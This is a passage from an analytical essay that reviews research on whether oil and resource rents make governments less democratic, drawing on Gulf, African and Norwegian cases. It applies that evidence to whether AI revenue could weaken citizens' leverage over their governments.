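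Outside the laboratory the effect was much weaker. In a survey of 2,514 Ugandans, interviewers told some people how much oil or aid money their household would have received if the government had divided it equally, and asked how they would have spent it. Among heads of household, this strengthened the feeling that the money was theirs by about 0.3 standard deviations. But their average score on an index of actions, such as sending messages to officials and supporting an anti-corruption group, rose by only 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil, and neither increase was statistically significant. People who began with little confidence in their political influence did seem to do more, though the evidence is marginal. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest that learning how much money they had missed out on may have discouraged some of the others.

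Together, the experiments make it likely that a new, visible tax prompts some people to demand more from their government, but people probably don't need to pay a tax to care how the government spends money. If AI revenue replaced the tax on their wages, citizens probably wouldn't stop making demands, at least where they see public money as their own.

### From demands to concessions

None of these experiments measured whether citizens' demands led a government to build a road or give up any power. The provincial government in Kananga judged its campaign a success and kept collecting, while the country's national elections, due in 2016, did not take place until 2018. A town hall meeting takes a government only an afternoon. As described earlier, a demand wins a concession only if refusing it would hurt the government more than granting it. If every payer in the city had stopped paying the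 property tax in protest, the provincial government would have lost just under 5% of its revenue. That is a real loss for a poor province, but a modest one compared with the 40% it lost with the diamonds.

Leaders can also try to reduce what citizens demand of them. Ahead of elections, Uganda's government abolished head taxes, many property taxes and some other direct taxes, and some observers think citizens put less pressure on it as a result. President Museveni has called the country's oil reserves "my oil". De la Cuesta and colleagues expect that leaders who know people demand more when they feel public money is theirs may make taxes less visible, or buy off or repress the people who feel this most strongly.

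Citizens could keep holding angry meetings and signing petitions long after their government had stopped depending on their taxes. To judge whether taxation still gives them leverage, it is more useful to know how much revenue they could withhold and how long the government could manage without it than to know how many of them complain.

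## Testing whether oil revenue makes governments less democratic

The provincial government in Kananga turned to its citizens for tax after it lost its diamonds. Oil-funded rentier states have less need to tax their citizens, and political scientists have long disputed whether this makes them less democratic. Much of the dispute is about what an oil state should be compared with.

Ross started the statistical debate in 2001 with data from 1966 to 1997. Ross measured democracy with Polity, an index from −10 (extreme autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and oil wealth as fuel exports divided by gross domestic product (GDP). Countries with more oil by this measure scored lower on democracy five years later, even after Ross allowed for differences in income and religion.

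According to *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013), the most common explanation is that oil money lets rulers cut taxes while spending more on patronage and public services. This buys off rivals and gives everyone else less reason to complain. Rulers can also spend the money on repression. In other theories, oil makes power more valuable, so rulers fight harder to keep it.

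Rulers have reason to buy people off with cheap fuel and government jobs only if those people could otherwise cause trouble. The intelligence curse is about citizens who are no longer worth paying. Of these explanations, repression is the closest to what Drago and Laine expect from AI.

Ross's 2001 measure of oil wealth can also create a false link between oil and autocracy. Suppose two countries each produce $10 billion of oil a year. The rich one, with a GDP of $500 billion, uses all of it at home, so its oil exports are 0% of GDP. The poor one, with a GDP of $40 billion, uses $2 billion and exports $8 billion, or 20% of GDP. If poor countries tend to be autocratic for other reasons, the measure will correlate with autocracy even if oil has no effect. Many later studies therefore use the value of oil production per person.

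### Comparing each country with itself

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a deeper objection. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so comparing it with Denmark can't separate the effect of oil from the countries' other differences. Causation could also run backward, for example if bad government stops other industries from developing and leaves a country dependent on oil.

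Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. Their main models use country fixed effects, which in essence subtract each country's long-run average from its figures. A country's geography or colonial history therefore can't explain the result, as long as its influence stays constant. The models test whether a country becomes less democratic as its own oil income rises.

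Researchers found no sign that oil revenue makes governments less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. In a model of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and reached a different conclusion for recent decades. One of their objections is that looking only at countries with oil can't show what oil does. Suppose an oil state's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 30 to 40 over twenty years, while similar countries without oil go from 30 to 60. The oil state's score may still be 20 points lower than it would have been without oil. The objection is a fair criticism of Haber and Menaldo's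 country-by-country analysis, but not of their model of 163 countries, which included countries without oil.

Their more important objection is that Haber and Menaldo's data combine about 175 years in which governments didn't usually capture most of the rent from oil with about 30 in which they did. No country produced any oil between 1800 and 1860, and in 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person at 2007 prices. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

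The rates at which countries became democracies fit this account:

| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Countries producing over $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% a year | 1.74% a year |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% a year | 1.56% a year |

A dictatorship with a constant 3.70% chance of becoming a democracy each year would have a 56% chance of doing so within 22 years, compared with 29% at a constant 1.56%. The gap opened after 1980 because other countries began to democratize more than twice as fast, while the oil producers' rate hardly changed. The question is therefore why oil producers did not also begin to democratize faster.

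Andersen and Ross then let the effect of oil in Haber and Menaldo's model change after a chosen year:

effect of oil = b + c × D,

where D is 0 up to 1980 and 1 afterward. With oil income in thousands of dollars per person and democracy on a scale from 0 to 100, b is 0.048 and c is −0.147. After 1980, then, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person goes with a fall of about 0.1 points in the next year's score, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. With the break in 1984 instead, the fall is about 0.3 points and is statistically significant.

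The choice of break year also matters over longer periods. In another version of the model, a large increase in oil income ($2,618 per person) goes with a fall of 1 point over five years if the break is in 1980 and 4.7 points if it is in 1984. The effect after 1980 is fairly consistent in direction but varies in size.

Andersen and Ross think control of the rents let autocrats withstand the wave of democratization, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. A stronger test would check whether oil began to hinder democracy sooner in countries that nationalized sooner. They didn't attempt this because governments often took five or ten years to gain control, which makes it hard to pick a single date for each country. If their explanation is right, oil hinders democracy only when the state captures the rent. By the same logic, AI profits would free a government from depending on its taxpayers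 only if it could capture them.

### Filling gaps in the data

Ahmadov's meta-analysis, which Ross summarizes, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative, robust and nontrivial effect on democracy. But combining studies doesn't remove an error that most of them share. Lall points out in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* that 27 of the 29 studies handled missing data mainly by dropping every incomplete observation. This can bias the results because dictatorships publish less data than democracies, so the gaps aren't random.

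Lall instead used multiple imputation. This method fills each gap with several plausible values, predicted from the available data, to produce several complete datasets. The researcher analyzes each one and averages the results. The more the results differ, the wider the margin of error.

The method undermined studies on both sides. Ross's 2001 analysis left out 42 of 157 countries entirely. The missing observations included many autocracies with little or no oil, so the link between oil and autocracy looked too strong. Filling the gaps cut the estimated effect to less than a quarter of its original size, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for differences between regions.

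Haber and Menaldo's analysis had the opposite problem because it left out data on 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become a democracy. Adding the missing data eliminated their finding that oil was associated with slightly more democracy, and made the negative shift that Andersen and Ross had found after 1980 almost 40% larger.

Lall's reanalysis is good support for an effect limited to recent decades because it covers studies that had disagreed with one another. But it relies on many estimates of missing data. Imputation increased the number of observations in the main Haber and Menaldo model from 10,195 to 17,206, and it works well only if the known data are a good guide to what is missing. A dictatorship that hides its oil revenue may differ from similar countries in ways that published data don't show.

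### Using price changes as natural experiments

A country's politics can affect how much oil it produces, but usually has little effect on the world price. In a 2011 study of 48 oil producers, Ramsay therefore used natural disasters in other parts of the world to estimate each country's oil income. A distant hurricane can raise the price of oil but is unlikely to affect a country's politics except through that price. Higher oil income was associated with less democracy, and the result held when Lall filled in missing data with estimates. Haber and Menaldo objected that major exporters often respond to such shocks by producing more, so the method may partly reflect lasting differences between large and small producers.

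Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, used price changes for each country's main export commodity, which was not always oil, to measure windfalls. Windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies and almost none in deeply entrenched autocracies, but they made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic. For example, Kazakhstan's president restricted political parties in 2002, after the oil price had doubled over three years, and the country's Polity score fell from −4 to −6. In El Salvador, after a boom in coffee prices, the government rigged an election in 1977 and attacked protesters, and the country's score fell from −1 to −6.

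Their model explains why the middle group might react most. A ruler receives rents A each year and spends part of them, B, on staying in power, by any means from buying votes to violence. A challenger succeeds with probability p(B), which falls as B rises. Higher rents make power more valuable to the ruler and provide more money to defend it. But each extra dollar buys less safety than the last, so a windfall changes little for a ruler who is already secure. Where rents are low, holding on to power is worth so little that the ruler allows open competition, and a small windfall doesn't change that.

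The result for entrenched autocracies may have a simpler cause, since a country already near −10, the lowest score on the Polity scale, has little room to fall. The result for democracies concerns changes in oil prices, so it doesn't rule out slower damage from decades of oil wealth. But it is evidence against the idea that leaders in a working democracy will use any sudden windfall to dismantle it.

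### Oil or the history of one region

Alternatively, the pattern may have more to do with the Middle East and North Africa than with oil. On this view, particular events in the region's history produced its lasting autocracies, and researchers have mistaken a regional pattern for a global one. For example, Britain protected several small Gulf monarchies before their independence. Without that protection, larger neighbors might have absorbed them, and there would be fewer rich oil autocracies.

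The evidence gives this explanation some support. In Ross's review, most of the countries with a lot of oil and no transition to democracy are in this region. Lall found that the effect in Ross's 2001 data disappears when missing values are imputed and the model allows for region. In Latin America, oil is associated with more democracy. Dunning's explanation is that oil can give wealthy elites in very unequal countries less reason to fear that a democracy will take their property.

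But the region can't be the whole explanation, because Russia, Angola, Gabon and Brunei also have a lot of oil and no lasting democracy. Controlling for region can also hide a real effect. If oil is one reason the Middle East is autocratic, a model that attributes everything the region has in common to its history will miss oil's effect. Country fixed effects account for features of the region that never change, but not for events such as wars or foreign support for its rulers since the 1970s, when the link with oil appears.

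### When oil production declines

If oil rents keep governments undemocratic, losing them should make governments more democratic. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this on 36 countries where oil production per person had peaked between 1960 and 2019. Each had at least five years of growth before the peak and ten years of decline after it. The exact year of a peak depends on geology and many separate decisions about individual oil fields, so it is hard to predict and unlikely to be timed for political reasons.

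Their measure of democracy runs from 0 to 1 and covers fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. For country c in year t, the model is

Y(c,t) = α(c) + γ(t) + β(R) + error,

where Y is the democracy score, α is the country's usual level, γ is the average for that year among the countries studied, and R is the number of years since the peak (negative before it). The values of β show how far countries move from the general trend as they approach and pass their peaks.

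In the ten years before the peak, β stayed close to zero. It then rose to about 5 percentage points five years after the peak, 7 after ten and 9 after fifteen. Given the standard error, the fifteen-year figure could be between roughly 3 and 15 points. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had gained relative to the trend.

The 22 countries that peaked after 1980 had gained about 13 points after fifteen years, roughly the gap between Denmark and Chile in 2019. Those that peaked earlier had gained about 8 points, which was not statistically significant. In the later group, the six largest producers per person gained about 20 points and the other 16 gained about 14, but these groups are too small for the difference to mean much.

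Other changes fit the proposed mechanism. In the 27 countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP over the decade after the peak, though this estimate is only borderline significant. Pro-democracy protests and electoral competition increased over the first six or seven years. State violence didn't change in the first decade and then fell sharply, so these governments apparently didn't crack down on the protests.

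The main threat to a causal reading is that another event at about the same time could explain the result. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries with a potentially important event near the peak, such as Libya's 1969 coup and Mexico's 1982 economic crisis, and the result held when they excluded those countries. They also argue that hardly any event would both increase freedom and cut oil production for a decade.

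The collapse of communism might be one. Hungary had one of the largest gains, and it became a democracy along with neighbors that had little oil to lose. Romania and Albania are also among the 36, and the robustness check, which removed 13 countries, kept all three. The United States had one of the largest gains too, although oil never paid for most of its government. Removing any one country made little difference to the average, but that doesn't test the effect of removing several such cases together.

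The results also depend on the comparison. The main results compare countries past their peak in oil production with other oil producers, or with the same countries at other times. Compared with 106 countries that produce no oil, the countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind in democracy until their peak, then roughly kept pace. Losing oil seems to have stopped the gap from widening but done little to close it. Oil producers remained much less democratic than other countries even after their peaks.

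The study is still some of the best evidence that oil revenue matters, because the change comes so soon after the peak and revenue falls at about the same time. It is weaker evidence that taxation is the reason. A government short of money may have to bargain with taxpayers, as the fiscal contract predicts, but it may also be unable to pay its supporters, or face protests because the economy is in trouble. The AI argument also depends on governments becoming less accountable when they gain a new source of revenue, which may not follow, because institutions that people win during a decline might well survive a later boom.

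### Keeping autocracies in place and breaking democracies

The evidence that oil helps autocracies survive is much stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. Ross notes that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully moved from autocracy to democracy since 1960. Lall's reanalysis of a study of 280 autocratic regimes also links oil to a lower risk of collapse after 1980, whether into democracy or another dictatorship. Several of those estimates are only marginally significant, and regional history may explain part of the pattern, but different methods mostly show an effect in the same direction.

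The studies in Ross's review disagree about how oil affects democracies. Some find that it makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it can help bring them down under certain conditions. Local studies in the United States, Brazil and Argentina find that windfalls help elected officials stay in office, which does not necessarily threaten democracy.

Lall's results are the main reason not to dismiss the second claim. When Lall filled in missing data by imputation, Morrison's finding that revenue from state-owned companies stabilizes democracies disappeared, and the estimate weakly suggested that this revenue destabilizes them. Ross's 2012 data also link oil to the failure of democracies after 1980.

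The estimated effect of oil revenue is about the same in countries with a GDP per person above $5,000 (0.133) as in those below it (0.123), but it is statistically significant only in the poorer group because the estimate for richer countries is much less precise. Lall suggests, based on this difference in significance, that the danger may be limited to poor democracies, but the data don't show that rich ones are safe.

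For an existing autocracy, the AI argument requires only the first claim, because AI revenue could help the government survive pressure that would otherwise force it to share power. For a democracy, it requires something closer to the second, which the oil evidence supports only weakly. The weakness of that evidence isn't very reassuring, though, since there are few oil-rich democracies outside the rich world, and even Norway still needs its people's work and taxes.

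## Comparing how oil-funded states treat their citizens

Oil may help autocrats stay in power, but autocrats with similar amounts of oil have treated their citizens very differently. Some provide free health care and secure government jobs, while others let children die of diseases that are cheap to prevent. None of these governments depends much on its citizens' taxes, so comparing them helps show what else protects people.

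### The theory of the rentier state

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 paper on Iran. As Ross recounts, Mahdavy meant a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, narrowed this to four conditions:

- Rents dominate the economy.
- They come from abroad.
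- Only a few people help to produce them, and everyone else distributes or spends them.
- The government receives most of them.

A rentier state's rents have to come from abroad. Landlords who live off rents at home need tenants who produce something, whereas foreign rents can support a country that produces very little. Tourism also brings in foreign money, but a country where most people work to earn it is not a rentier state.

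Beblawi's essay also appeared in Beblawi and Luciani's *The Rentier State* (1987). In the same book, Giacomo Luciani contrasts production states, which live by taxing the domestic economy, with allocation states, which mainly distribute money from abroad. Beblawi expected people who pay virtually no taxes to demand much less say in politics. An oil state's budget is a spending plan, and an ambitious citizen may get more by seeking a contract or a job than by campaigning for a different government.

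That prediction looks doubtful. Iran, Mahdavy's own example, had a revolution nine years after the paper came out, and the later experiments in Ghana and Uganda found that people cared as much about oil money as about taxes. The theory also doesn't explain why a ruler who needs nothing from people would share the money at all.

### Living off other people's work in the Gulf

According to Beblawi, oil provided more than 90% of government revenue in the Arab oil states of the 1980s but employed no more than 2 to 3% of workers. The money went to the state, and rulers passed some of it on in many ways. In the early 1950s, Kuwait's emir began buying land from prominent families at prices that bore little relation to market value. Governments provided schooling and health care free or at very low cost. They also gave a job to almost any citizen who wanted one, and civil servants tended to see their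 main duty as being in the office during working hours.

Citizenship became a source of income. Foreign companies could sell their goods only through local agents, and foreigners who wanted to practice a trade needed a citizen to sponsor them, usually for a share of the proceeds. Kuwaitis traded their citizenship certificates, which came with a right to buy shares in new companies. When an unofficial stock market crashed in 1982, the government compensated investors it classed as small, including anyone owed up to 2 million dinars ($6.75 million).

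Most employed Kuwaitis still work for the government, foreigners still fill most private-sector jobs, and still nobody pays tax on a salary. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a US think tank, describes an "authoritarian bargain" in which Arab governments provided welfare, jobs and security in exchange for political compliance.

Foreign workers are outside this bargain. Beblawi calls them "part of the labor force but not of the society", and notes that governments restricted their careers and political integration more tightly as oil wealth grew in the 1970s. Kuwait could hardly function for a week without its foreign workers, yet citizens get nearly all the benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments serve the people they depend on. The earlier formula offers an explanation: what people can win is limited by whichever way of refusing them harms the government less. Waiting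 out a general strike by foreigners would be very damaging, but the government could suppress it fairly easily by deporting the strikers and recruiting replacements.

Gulf governments have recently introduced new taxes and cut subsidies. In *Refinancing the Rentier State*, Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019) expect this to cause trouble among citizens used to generous support in return for their allegiance. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but it still has no elected national parliament. This is a short test of the fiscal contract, in which rulers grant representation in return for taxes, since France's kings governed without calling their assembly for more than 170 years. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla even calls the Gulf economies "post-oil and post-rentier", according to the Belfer Center (2026).

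### The rise and suspension of Kuwait's parliament

Kuwaitis had an elected parliament with real power for most of the past sixty years, even though they paid almost no tax. After independence in 1961, an assembly in which two-thirds of the members were elected drafted a constitution that gave parliament substantial power over laws and ministers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The emir already had plenty of oil money, so a need for taxes cannot explain this concession. A likelier reason is that Iraq had claimed Kuwait within days of independence, which made Kuwaitis' loyalty valuable.

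Members of Kuwait's parliament used their power mainly to protect citizens' share of the oil money. FPRI's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025) reports that they blocked VAT and cuts to public-sector wages and subsidies. They also demanded concessions before approving the emir's choice of crown prince. This use of power often led to deadlock. Kuwait held ten elections in the 18 years from 2006, and Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* attributes delays to a new refinery and a law on government debt to the conflict between parliament and cabinet.

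In May 2024 Emir Mishal dissolved a parliament that voters had elected only weeks before, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The emir and the cabinet now make the laws. Since then the government has also moved against individual critics and against citizenship itself:

- In June 2026 it revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people, in a country with about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026).
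- In August it took away naturalized citizens' right to vote or stand for parliament, as reported in Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). Their descendants count as naturalized forever.
- In September the country's highest appeal court sentenced five former members of parliament to between one and three years in prison, and another court upheld an eight-year sentence for a sixth. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that the charges included spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers. Some of the cases began with posts criticizing compulsory fingerprint and face scans.

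Parliament was still closed when the courts issued these rulings. Its closure shows how weak a vote can be when voters have little else to withhold. The emir did not risk a tax revolt, because citizens paid hardly any tax.

Kuwaitis have recovered their parliament before, however. Emirs also suspended it in 1976 and 1986, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the 2024 order repeats the wording of the 1976 one almost exactly. Elections resumed in 1981 and 1992, and neither suspension made later members more obedient. The second restoration followed Iraq's invasion of 1990, when the ruling family, in exile and in need of Kuwaitis' support, promised to bring the constitution back. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in 2026. The government stopped its weekly announcements of lost citizenship when the war on Iran began in February, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait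 Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, though a government at war has other reasons to delay administrative work. If this reading is right, Kuwaitis' leverage has come less from their work or taxes than from their rulers' need for loyalty against a foreign enemy.

### How far the Gulf resembles an automated economy

In a fully automated economy, machines would do what foreign workers do in the Gulf, and citizens would live on whatever share of the output they could claim. The Gulf monarchies have had a similar arrangement for about seventy years. Most Gulf citizens are far better off than their grandparents were, which counts against the prediction that governments will neglect people who are no longer productive. The Gulf's experience also suggests that people can live comfortably for a very long time without political power.

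The Gulf states differ from an economy run by AI in several ways, and most of these differences suggest that citizens would have less leverage under AI. Gulf rulers can get rich without their citizens, but they still rely on them to run the ministries and command the police and the army. AI that could replace all these people would end that reliance. Rulers of a mostly foreign population also have a particular reason to keep their own nationals loyal, which they would not have if machines did the work instead of foreigners.

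How generous a state can be depends partly on how many people share the money. Kuwait is generous to its citizens, who are about a third of its residents. Revoking citizenship reduces the number of people with a claim on the oil money, whatever the government's motive. A government that shared out AI revenue by citizenship could reduce claims the same way. A country with 100 million citizens would need enormous rents to treat all of them as Kuwait treats 1.5 million.

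An automated economy might have more to share with its citizens than an oil-funded state with the same output. Foreign workers in oil-funded states spend much of their pay or send it home to support their families, while machines don't need wages.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and the threat of revolt

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, use the pair to show how differently such rulers can behave:

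| | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths per 1,000 births | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The two rows measure different things. Child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five, and infant mortality only those before the age of one. Since every infant death is also a child death, Equatorial Guinea's child mortality can't have been lower than the figures shown, and the true gap in 2010 was at least as wide as it looks. (The Equatorial Guinea figures are high enough that they may really be for children under five.)

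A bigger problem is that Oman began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea had no large oil income until the mid-1990s. For more than half of the period, Equatorial Guinea's government had little oil money to spend on clinics. The slow fall since 1971 is therefore weak evidence of neglect, but the level in 2010 is much stronger evidence because the government had been rich for over a decade by then.

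Oil did not make Oman's government generous at first. Sultan Said, who ruled until 1970, spent 75% of the 1968 budget on defense, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. The country had three schools. The sultan thought schooling bred rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A revolt that began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965 became a Marxist campaign to take over the whole country. Its supporters complained mainly of poverty amid growing oil wealth. By 1970 the rebels seemed to be winning in the south, and a second group had begun attacks in the north. Sultan Said's son Qaboos deposed him that July with British backing, and within days began work on schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year. Government spending more than doubled in 1971 but was still only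 92% of revenue.

Eibl and Hertog conclude from this that rulers with oil money would rather keep it, but share it widely when a mass movement threatens to overthrow them. Poor rulers who face the same threat must choose between soldiers and schools, while oil lets a ruler pay for both. Qaboos paid for both, with defense and security still taking 45% of a much larger budget in 1975. In their account, rulers also prefer providing services to sharing power because it leaves them in control of later decisions. Omanis got hospitals long before they got any elected body, and the one they have now is weak.

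The explanation applies only to certain threats. Better clinics are unlikely to satisfy separatists, who want their own state, and a ruler facing a plot among insiders has reason to bribe those insiders. In 2004, Equatorial Guinea's president survived an attempted coup by foreign mercenaries, which gave him a reason to hire better guards but gave the public no bargaining power.

To see whether the pattern holds beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog used expert ratings to find countries where a movement posed a substantial threat to the regime. For each one, they combined data from countries without such a movement to estimate what would have happened without the threat. In oil-rich countries whose rulers faced a movement trying to seize the central government, access to health care and education became more equal over the next 15 years. Secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than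 the estimate. There was no consistent improvement in countries without oil, or where the rebels were separatists.

This evidence is useful because it includes countries where the threat arose and little improved. But it is observational, and revolts don't happen at random. Bad public services may help cause them. The results seem to come from left-wing movements in particular, which makes sense if those are the ones that demand redistribution. Repression also increased after these threats, so revolts that led to more schools often led to more police as well.

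The Omani case also bears on Drago and Laine's worry that such gains won't last. The army had beaten the rebels by 1976, yet the government has kept providing generous services since. Eibl and Hertog suggest that rulers hesitate to cut popular programs because doing so would give opponents something to rally around. When protests reached Oman in 2011, Qaboos ordered the creation of 50,000 jobs. So the threat of unrest may never have gone away completely, and the services might not outlast a technology that made protest hopeless.

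### Norway and Botswana

Oil companies found Norway's first big field in 1969. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts and a critical press, as the economist Steinar Holden points out in a passage that Drago and Laine quote. It had also had a national insurance system since 1967. Norwegians therefore didn't need oil money, or a revolt over it, to get a welfare state.

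Norway's government collects most of the country's oil rent by taxing oil companies' profits at 78% and by owning shares in oil fields. It puts this money into a fund that invests only abroad. Parliament decides each year how much to take out, and since 2001 governments have followed a guideline to spend no more, on average, than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. When the fund was worth $1.7 trillion, 3% was $51 billion, or roughly $9,000 for each Norwegian.

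Norwegians still pay substantial income taxes and a 25% VAT. Norway's guideline on spending oil money helps keep those taxes in place by stopping ministers from replacing them with oil money in good years. But the guideline is not a law, and a parliamentary majority could abandon it at any time. It works because parties and voters want it to. Kuwait set up its first investment fund in 1953, decades before Norway, but the fund did not keep Kuwait's parliament open.

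Botswana was far poorer when it became independent in 1966, with about 12 kilometers of paved road and 22 university graduates. Geologists found diamonds the following year, and the government later mined them through a joint company with De Beers. Diamonds have since provided most of Botswana's exports and about a third of government revenue in a typical year. The government spent much of the money on roads, schools and clinics, and for three decades the economy was among the fastest-growing in the world.

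The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson trace Botswana's success to institutions that existed before diamonds were discovered there. Tswana chiefs governed through the kgotla, a public assembly where men could criticize the chief, and British rule was too light to destroy it. The leaders who took over at independence were mostly cattle owners, who stood to gain from secure property and good roads. They also moved mineral rights from the tribes to the national government, which gave the regions less to fight over.

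Botswana held regular elections, but the Botswana Democratic Party won all of them for 58 years, until voters removed it in October 2024. The party fell to 4 of the 61 elected seats, the opposition leader Duma Boko became president, and the defeated president conceded promptly. This is good evidence that the elections were real. But diamond sales had slumped and unemployment was high, so the result does not show that voters could have removed a government with plenty of rent to spend. Botswana may partly fit the pattern in countries past their peak in oil production, where electoral competition grew as oil revenue fell.

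### Whether earlier institutions made the difference

The usual lesson from Norway and Botswana is that good institutions protect people if they are in place before the money arrives. Set beside the other cases, this looks plausible:

| Country | Who receives the rent | Who does the work | What citizens get | What citizens can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | The state | Foreigners in most private jobs, citizens in government | Jobs, subsidies, untaxed salaries | A lot until 2024, little since |
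| Oman after 1970 | The state, under the sultan | Citizens and many foreigners | Schools, clinics, government jobs | Little, except through unrest |
| Equatorial Guinea | The president's circle | Citizens, mostly poor, and foreign oil staff | Very little | Almost nothing |
| Norway | The state, mostly through its fund | Mainly citizens | A large welfare state, partly tax-funded | A change of government |
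| Botswana | The state and De Beers | Mainly citizens | Schools, clinics, roads | A change of government, as in 2024 |

Norway and Botswana are weak evidence that strong institutions protect citizens, because people picked them as examples for having turned out well. Suppose that eight of the ten resource-rich countries that treat their citizens well had strong institutions beforehand, but so did 32 of the 40 that treat their citizens badly. The share is 80% in both groups, so the institutions made no difference. A fair test would start with all the countries that had such institutions and check how they later treated their citizens.

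Some established political institutions failed. Venezuela had held competitive elections for 15 years when oil prices soared in 1973, and it lost its democracy after 1998. Kuwait's parliament was 13 years old when the emir first suspended it, soon after the same price rise. Lesotho has a tradition of public assemblies much like Botswana's kgotla, but its prime minister annulled an election in 1970 after losing it. If Botswana had gone the same way, few people would now praise the kgotla, so there is a risk of calling institutions strong only because they survived.

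Studies whose cases weren't chosen by outcome support the claim more strongly. Masi and Ricciuti's work on oil discoveries and Caselli and Tesei's on windfalls, both described earlier, fit Norway well, but they provide little evidence about countries with young or contested democracies, such as Venezuela in 1973.

Oman shows that people can get good schools and clinics without any such institutions. But without them, people seem to have no reliable way to remove a government that stops providing these services. The case for earlier institutions is therefore stronger for political power than for living standards.

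The cases also don't show whether citizens kept their power because of good institutions or because their governments depended on them. Norway and Botswana had the better institutions, but their governments also still needed citizens to do most of the work and, especially in Norway, to pay taxes. Kuwait comes closest to a country with a real parliament whose rulers hardly needed its people's work or taxes. Its parliament protected citizens' incomes effectively for decades but could not stop the emir from suspending it. The four-year limit on the suspension runs out in May 2028. If elections resume then with parliament's old powers intact, and without a foreign threat to force them, Kuwait will become much better evidence that institutions can survive when rulers don't depend on citizens.

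## Deciding how far AI wealth resembles oil wealth

Kuwait, Norway and Botswana all earned their resource rents by selling to economies that depended on human labor. Drago and Laine expect AI income to affect governments much as oil income has, only more strongly. But the two kinds of income differ in several ways, some of which favor citizens.

### Differences that may protect citizens

Oil made many governments rich while their countries were still poor, autocratic or both. Much of the income from AI goes to American companies, and the United States had competitive elections and a capable tax authority long before it had AI. That makes it more like Norway, which struck oil in 1969, than Oman, which began exporting oil in 1967. Oil discoveries and price booms mostly did not damage established democracies, so the resource curse from AI should be weaker in countries that were already democratic,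 which does not include China, the other leading AI power.

AI also belongs mainly to private companies, whereas governments own most of the world's oil. A government that wants revenue from AI has to tax firms that can lobby, sue or build their next data center abroad. This restrains the government, but the companies hold the bargaining power, as other mobile taxpayers do. Citizens benefit only where they want the same things as the companies, such as honest courts.

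An oil company has to go where the oil is and pay the government there for access. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies instead present themselves as suppliers of a resource that every country can supposedly "grow" for itself. The paper warns that this pitch can hide ways the companies extract resources from the countries they supply. If most countries end up buying AI from abroad, they will resemble oil importers, and importing oil does not free a government from relying on taxes. Their citizens could still lose leverage at work, while their governments would gain no new income to share with them.

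No country makes advanced AI alone. American firms design most of the chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them using Dutch machines, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. A government funded by AI could therefore lose its income if a foreign supplier cut it off. But this dependence on other governments and companies helps citizens only if those outsiders choose to act on their behalf.

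Oil is also said to harm the rest of an economy by drawing workers and investment away from factories. AI could raise output in almost every industry, but this difference may matter less than it seems. Frankel (2026) argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?* that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that growing oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. Higher output also gives workers leverage only if firms still need them to produce it. Lorica (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's IPO*, a commentary on the stock market listing of the company that makes Claude, that companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper to write, but may simply have less work to give people when they can process insurance claims faster.

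### Differences that may make the curse worse

Oil gives a government money without making anyone's work less useful. In the invented country from earlier, enduring a general strike costs the government $20 billion a year and suppressing it costs $12 billion. Suppose $8 billion of the $20 billion is lost tax and the rest is damage from power cuts, closed hospitals and so on. Oil revenue could make up for the lost tax, which would reduce the cost of enduring the strike to $12 billion. Citizens could still force concessions worth up to $12 billion, as before. AI that also did the strikers' work could cut the cost of enduring the strike to $3 billion, and citizens could then win at most $3 billion in concessions. Oil money can also reduce citizens' leverage by paying for more police, but police are people who can refuse orders.

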